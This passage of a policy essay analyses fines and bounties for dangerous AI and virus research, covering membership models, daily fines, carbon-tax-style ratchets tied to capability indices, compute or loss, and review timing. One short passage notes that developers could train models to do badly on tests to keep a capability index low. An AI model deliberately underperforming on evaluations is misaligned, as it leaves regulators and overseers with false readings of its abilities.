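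That support would change a lot, since the threats that stopped the levy could be used to promote a fine. Pathogen research may be a better place for the United States and China to start, because they earn little from making viruses more contagious and would lose little by agreeing to punish it.

### How large a fine will members accept?

A large fine deters cheating, but it can frighten honest developers away from an agreement, because inspectors sometimes make mistakes. A simple model from August 2026 shows how a regulator could be caught between these two problems. In the model, a developer can join an agreement and obey it, join and secretly cheat, or stay out. The amounts could be in billions of euros, and all the inputs are illustrative.

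| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of membership | 0.48 |
| C | Cost of obeying the rules | 0.20 |
| G | Extra gain from cheating | 0.35 |
| H | Cost of hiding it | 0.10 |
| p | Chance of a fine for a cheat | 50% |
| q | Chance of a mistaken fine for an honest member | 6% |

If F is the fine, the three choices are worth

obeying = V − C − q × F

cheating = V + G − H − p × F

staying out = 0

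Obeying beats cheating only if

F > (G + C − H) ÷ (p − q) = 0.45 ÷ 0.44 = 1.02

and it beats staying out only if

F < (V − C) ÷ q = 0.28 ÷ 0.06 = 4.67

The fine therefore has to be between 1.02 and 4.67. If it is smaller, members cheat, and if it is larger, honest developers leave.

The value of membership depends on how much of the frontier industry belongs to the agreement and is open to credible checks. The model sets V at 0.80 times that share, and the table assumes a share of 60 per cent. With a fine of 1.46, near the middle of the model's calculations, developers will join only if

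share covered > (C + q × F) ÷ 0.80 = 0.2876 ÷ 0.80 = 36%

This creates a problem at the start because the first developer to join is the only member. An agreement could avoid this by taking effect only once enough members have signed, as a deposit scheme does.

Raising the fine makes the problem worse. At a fine of 4, developers would join only if the agreement covered more than 55 per cent of the industry. If coverage fell below about 33 per cent, no fine would work, because any fine large enough to stop cheating would also drive honest members away.

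Better detection is more useful than a larger fine because it discourages cheats without scaring honest members. If the chance of catching a cheat fell from 50 to 25 per cent, the smallest effective fine would rise from 1.02 to 2.37. Fining honest members by mistake also weakens the scheme. If they had a 20 per cent chance of being fined, no fine would both deter cheats and be acceptable to honest members.

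The weakest assumption is that staying out is worth nothing. An outsider can benefit from the safety that members' restraint provides, and may overtake them while they hold back. If these advantages were worth 0.20, the agreement would have to cover 61 per cent of the industry, rather than 36, before anyone wanted to join. If staying out instead cost an outsider 0.20, because of tariffs or import bans, the threshold would fall to 11 per cent. That lower threshold is the argument for a club that penalises outsiders, though the true figure could be very different.

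Joining is also voluntary in the model. A company can't opt out of its own country's criminal law, so the upper limit matters less for a domestic fine. It matters for governments, which can leave a treaty, and for companies that can move to a country that never signed one.

### What governments offer now

On 29 September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. The accord also doesn't bind foreign governments or companies.

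Gan modelled three laboratories racing from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts. A common rule limiting the computing they could use for research lengthened the race from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. The model's inputs are illustrative too, and a lower starting risk makes the benefit smaller. When only one laboratory followed the rule, its rivals slowed down less than they did under the common rule. Audits might make each laboratory safer, but in the model they don't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster.

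Britain wants a broader agreement on AI, but its stated aims don't include fines for developers or tariffs on countries that refuse to sign. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The stated aims are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

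Such agreements are typical so far. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI's risks were still voluntary, although a few governments had begun to turn them into law. Countries may well sign the Manchester Compact, since signing would require little of them. The independent checks would be worth having even without penalties, because governments can't fine research in one another's countries until they can detect it.

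## Raising and lowering fines over time

A new fine is based partly on guesses about how much developers will gain from breaking the rule and how often courts will convict them. Premise 6 treats a wrong guess as easy to correct. Extinction Bounties says that if research is still too fast, the state can "simply ratchet up the economic fines". The site doesn't explain how to measure whether research is too fast or who would set the new fine.

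### Ordinary ways to raise a fine

If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, a fixed fine loses about a quarter of its real value in ten years. American agencies therefore adjust most civil penalties for inflation every January. This preserves a fine's real value but doesn't increase it. A fine set as a share of turnover, like the EU's, rises as the company's turnover grows, with a lag of a year.

A legislature can also write increases into the law. A fine of 12 billion dollars that rose by 20 per cent a year would reach about 30 billion after five years. Companies could plan for the increases, but legislators would have to guess years ahead how fast research would advance.

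Fines can also rise for repeat offenders. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why most American factories obeyed pollution rules although regulators seldom fined them. In his model, the regulator keeps a list of factories that have broken the rules, inspects them more often, and punishes them more severely. A factory gets off the list only by passing an inspection. A factory may therefore obey to stay off the list, even when obeying costs more than the fine it could expect that year.

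Raising and lowering fines over time suits a factory that will run for decades, or a virology laboratory that does many small experiments in one building. It suits frontier AI less well, because a developer may need only one forbidden training run to build a dangerous model, and its founders could do the next run through a new company with a clean record.

### A million dollars per person per day

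Extinction Bounties warns that a secret AI project might accept a single fine of 1 million dollars as the price of several more months of work. It therefore proposes that there be no "refractory period" after a fine, during which the offender would be safe from another. Hunters would name the dates of the offence, and if the project continued, they could file again using much of the same evidence. In the extreme case, it says, the fine could reach 1 million dollars per person per day.

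For a team of 100 people working through a 30-day month, that comes to

100 people × 30 days × 1 million = 3 billion dollars

A training run of 100 days would cost the same team 10 billion dollars in fines. With a 30 per cent chance of having to pay, the expected penalty would be 3 billion, which is what the company in the earlier examples hoped to gain. If the run lasted one more day, the expected penalty would exceed that gain.

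Daily fines are meant to make people stop, but they work only while somebody can pay them. A company worth $4 billion that pays its team's fines has nothing left after 40 days, and an engineer who owns $2 million has nothing left after two. After that, another day's fine gives neither of them a reason to stop.

Daily fines also reward bounty hunters for waiting. If hunters keep the whole fine, evidence worth 100 million dollars on the first day is worth 3 billion after a month, as long as nobody else reports the project first, and by then the model may be finished. The law could fine offenders for every day but pay hunters for only the last three days before they report. The fine for a month would then be ten times the bounty, though, and Hanson thinks the state must ban private deals once the fine is about three times the bounty.

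Raising fines over time without raising bounties widens the gap between the two. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that high fines and low bounties make deterrence cheaper, but says that keeping the two close together "avoids many problems".

### Charges that follow a measurement

Climate economists have worked out in more detail how a charge could respond to events. In *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions*, the economist Ross McKitrick proposed a carbon tax that depends on the temperature of the air up to 16 kilometres above the tropics, where climate models predict that carbon dioxide will cause the fastest warming. The tax would start at about 10 dollars a tonne and stay there if there were no warming, but it could pass 200 dollars by 2100 if warming matched the highest forecasts.

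McKitrick, who doubts that warming is a serious problem, published the proposal in 2013 with a group that opposes most climate policy. He hoped that both sides would accept the tax because each would expect temperatures to match its own predictions. He answered the objection that the tax is based on past temperatures by saying that investors plan ahead. A company building a pulp mill cares about the tax ten years from now, and could buy contracts that fix its future cost. The price of those contracts would reflect what people with money at stake expected.

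The blog MasterResource pointed out a drawback of this compromise. The tax has to start low in case the sceptics are right, so it must rise sharply if they are wrong.

The same bargain might appeal to people who disagree about AI, but a developer can hide a model, which no company can do with the temperature of the tropics. Warming can also be observed over decades, while the first clear evidence that a virus experiment was too dangerous might be a pandemic.

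*Adding Quantity Certainty to a Carbon Tax Through a Tax Adjustment Mechanism* (Hafstead, Metcalf and Williams, 2017) instead discusses taxes that respond to emissions. Under a rule Metcalf had suggested earlier, the tax normally rises by 4 per cent a year above inflation. If total emissions exceed a target, it rises by 10 per cent a year until they are back on target. After five years, a 25-dollar tax would reach about 30 dollars at the lower rate and 40 at the higher one.

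The rise can also depend on the size of the miss:

percentage rise = α × percentage by which emissions exceed the target

Here α sets how strongly the tax responds. If α is 10 and emissions are 3 per cent too high, the tax rises by 30 per cent. Hafstead and colleagues cap the rise at 100 per cent in their example.

Switzerland has tried a version with fixed steps. Its levy on heating fuels began at 12 francs a tonne in 2008, and the law listed increases that would apply if emissions missed certain targets. Emissions missed them, and the levy rose to 60 francs in 2014, 96 in 2018 and its legal maximum of 120 in 2022. These increases took effect because the law already contained them, but voters narrowly rejected a government proposal in 2021 to raise the maximum to 210 francs.

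*Designing and Evaluating a US Carbon Tax Adjustment Mechanism* (Hafstead and Williams, 2020) found in simulations that automatically adjusting a carbon tax can make future emissions much more certain, although most design choices improved some results and worsened others.

### A worked rule for AI

A similar rule for AI needs an indicator, a target and a step. The indicator could be the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The target could be that the best score rises by no more than 5 points a year. If G is the actual rise, the step could be

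percentage change in the fine = 50 × (G − 5) ÷ 5

with a limit of 100 per cent on any increase. The table starts with a fine of 12 billion dollars for each forbidden training run.

| Year | Rise in best score | Change in fine | New fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 points | +100% | 24.0 billion |
| 2 | 9 points | +40% | 33.6 billion |
| 3 | 5 points | none | 33.6 billion |
| 4 | 3 points | −20% | 26.9 billion |

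The rule copies the carbon tax too closely. A carbon tax applies to every tonne, so a higher rate affects everyone who emits, whereas a fine applies only to people who break the law. Doubling the fine will not slow the rise in the score if that rise comes from companies finding better legal ways to use models, or from a foreign state's laboratory. Officials need to know why they missed the target before they decide that the fine was too low.

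The score is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154, with a likely range from 151.5 to 158.4. A 3-point error that overstated progress would raise the fine by an extra 30 per cent, or 3.6 billion dollars in the first year. For carbon taxes, Hafstead and colleagues describe a remedy of leaving the rate unchanged while emissions stay within a narrow band around the target. A band of 3 points either side would prevent this mistake, but would also let the best score rise by 8 points a year with no response.

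Developers can keep the index artificially low by withholding their best model from the testers or training it to do badly on the tests. If the true rise were 15 points but the public models showed only 5, the fine would stay at 12 billion instead of doubling.

The tests may also become too easy. Once the best models answer every question in an index, the score stops rising, and the rule would then halve the fine every year while the models were at their most capable. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that developers may have to test models on problems nobody has solved.

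### Why computing power is a poor indicator

Training computation seems harder to fake, because a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity. But it no longer tracks ability well. Kaplan (2026) reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. One commenter guesses in reply that Anthropic's strongest models used more, so computation may still indicate ability at the top of the range.

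A fine that began at 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of those models. A ratchet based on the largest training run could do worse, because if developers learned to build better models with less computation, the rule would lower the fine as the models improved.

Lowering the threshold helps for a while. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers since June, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this could burden smaller developers and help richer ones, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. As training methods improve, the threshold will have to keep falling, and each cut will cover more small companies.

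### Other ways to measure progress

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would compare how well their models predict text that was not in their training data. The prediction error, called pretraining loss, falls as a model improves.

Loss would have been a bad basis for a fine in recent years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Much of the progress in between came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3. The two had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so a fine based on loss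 would have missed the 22-point gain.

A limit on loss would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Loss figures from different companies aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides each word into more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes its error per token look smaller. Testing every model on the same passages and measuring the error per letter would remove most of that difference, but would still not account for reinforcement learning.

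Some indicators measure the danger more directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders would need access to the company to check any of these.

A company's own judgement can give an earlier warning than any test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI doubling the pace at which AI improves. In November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it had observed. If that statement had automatically raised a fine, the company would have had a strong reason not to make it.

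OpenAI and Anthropic also published their loss figures voluntarily. They might stop if the figures could cost them billions, so a law would have to make reporting mandatory and provide for audits. Using several indicators would make cheating harder but false alarms more common. If three indicators each had an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, and any one of them could raise the fine, the chance of an unjustified increase would be 27 per cent.

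### Reviews that come too late

Even a perfect indicator is of little use if officials read it too late. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post from the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A schedule of fines based on the earlier trend would have been badly wrong within months.

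A yearly review might achieve little in the 18-month race that Gan modelled. The laboratories take 15 months to get halfway, so a review at month 12 would find progress less than half complete. The next review would come six months after the race ended. In the model, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, between the two reviews.

Hafstead and colleagues favour small, frequent adjustments to a carbon tax, but expect them to happen at most once a year. A fine for dangerous AI research might need a review every month. Raising it that often is easy in theory, but a developer will take the new fine seriously only if courts can convict before the research is finished.

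### How a higher fine can backfire

People rush to act before a cost goes up. Japanese shoppers hurried to buy cars and appliances before the country's sales tax rose from 5 to 8 per cent in April 2014. Suppose the fine for a forbidden training run will rise from 2 billion dollars to 12 billion on 1 January. If a company has a 30 per cent chance of having to pay, its expected penalty will rise from 600 million to 3.6 billion. A company that values the run at 3 billion and had planned it for the following spring would pay up to 2.4 billion extra to finish it by the end of December.

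A rule based on an index has the same problem, because developers can see the index climbing before officials announce the new fine. Charging by the day helps a little, since a developer whose run is still going in January would owe the higher rate from then on. The state can't simply apply the increase to work already done. The US Constitution forbids raising the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it.

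Fines that only go up can also encourage larger offences. In 1970 George Stigler pointed out that if a thief will lose a hand for stealing 5 dollars, he may as well steal 5,000. The extra penalty for a worse offence discourages offenders from committing it, an effect called marginal deterrence. This effect disappears when every offence already carries the maximum penalty.

The table shows how this could happen to a company worth 4 billion dollars that can break the law with either a small training run or a giant one. The chance of conviction is 30 per cent, and the company can't lose more than it owns.

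| | Small run | Giant run |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the run | 500 million | 1.3 billion |
| Original fine | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Average profit after the fine | 200 million | 100 million |
| Fine after doubling twice | 4 billion | 16 billion |
| Average profit after the higher fine | −700 million | 100 million |

Under the original fines, the company chooses the small run. After the increases, either run could cost it everything, so it chooses the giant one. In this case, the increases have made the research more dangerous. Raising the chance of conviction to 51 per cent would have worked better, because the original fines would then deter both runs.

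The companies affected will also try to get the fine reduced. Even a developer that obeys the law has a reason to lobby if courts make mistakes. With a 2 per cent chance of a wrongful conviction, a 12-billion-dollar fine costs a law-abiding company 240 million dollars on average, and doubling the fine doubles that. Hafstead and colleagues warn that very large increases make Congress more likely to intervene. New York cut its fines for AI companies before the law took effect.

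### When to lower a fine, and who should decide

Hafstead and colleagues see no particular reason why a carbon tax should only go up. If cheap solar power cuts emissions, a lower tax may be enough to keep them down. A fine on research is different, since progress may have slowed only because developers fear the fine. Under the worked rule, a year with no progress would cut a fine of 12 billion dollars to 6 billion. The company that needed a fine of more than 10 billion to deter it would then start its research again.

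Better reasons to lower a fine are that violations have become easier to detect or the research has become less dangerous. If the chance of conviction rises from 30 to 60 per cent, half the fine gives the same expected penalty. A fine on experiments with a family of viruses could fall once a vaccine protects people against the whole family. For AI, Pachocki suggests that developers stop at an agreed limit until they can understand and monitor their models better, for example by finding a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. A legislature could reduce the fine when outside experts confirm that developers have made such an improvement.

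One good argument for starting with a high fine and lowering it later is that announcing a possible reduction would encourage companies to wait, rather than hurry to act before an increase. The initial fine would still need to be low enough to allow a larger penalty for the worst offences.

Fixed rules are harder for later politicians to weaken, while discretion lets them respond to new information. Hafstead and colleagues consider letting an independent agency set a carbon tax, much as the Federal Reserve sets interest rates, but they doubt that Congress would hand over that power. They also mention economist Joseph Aldy's proposal that the president recommend a new rate and Congress vote for or against it.

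A fine on research could combine these approaches. The legislature would define the offence and set a minimum and a maximum fine. An independent agency would measure progress, adjust the fine within those limits and publish its reasons. The legislature could vote to overrule it. Neither the agency nor its staff should receive any money from the fines, since they would then profit from raising them.

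An international agreement would need a maximum too. In the model of voluntary membership described earlier, a fine of 1.46 billion euros deterred cheating without driving out honest developers, who would leave if the fine passed 4.67 billion. Doubling the fine twice would raise it to 5.84 billion, so they would leave.
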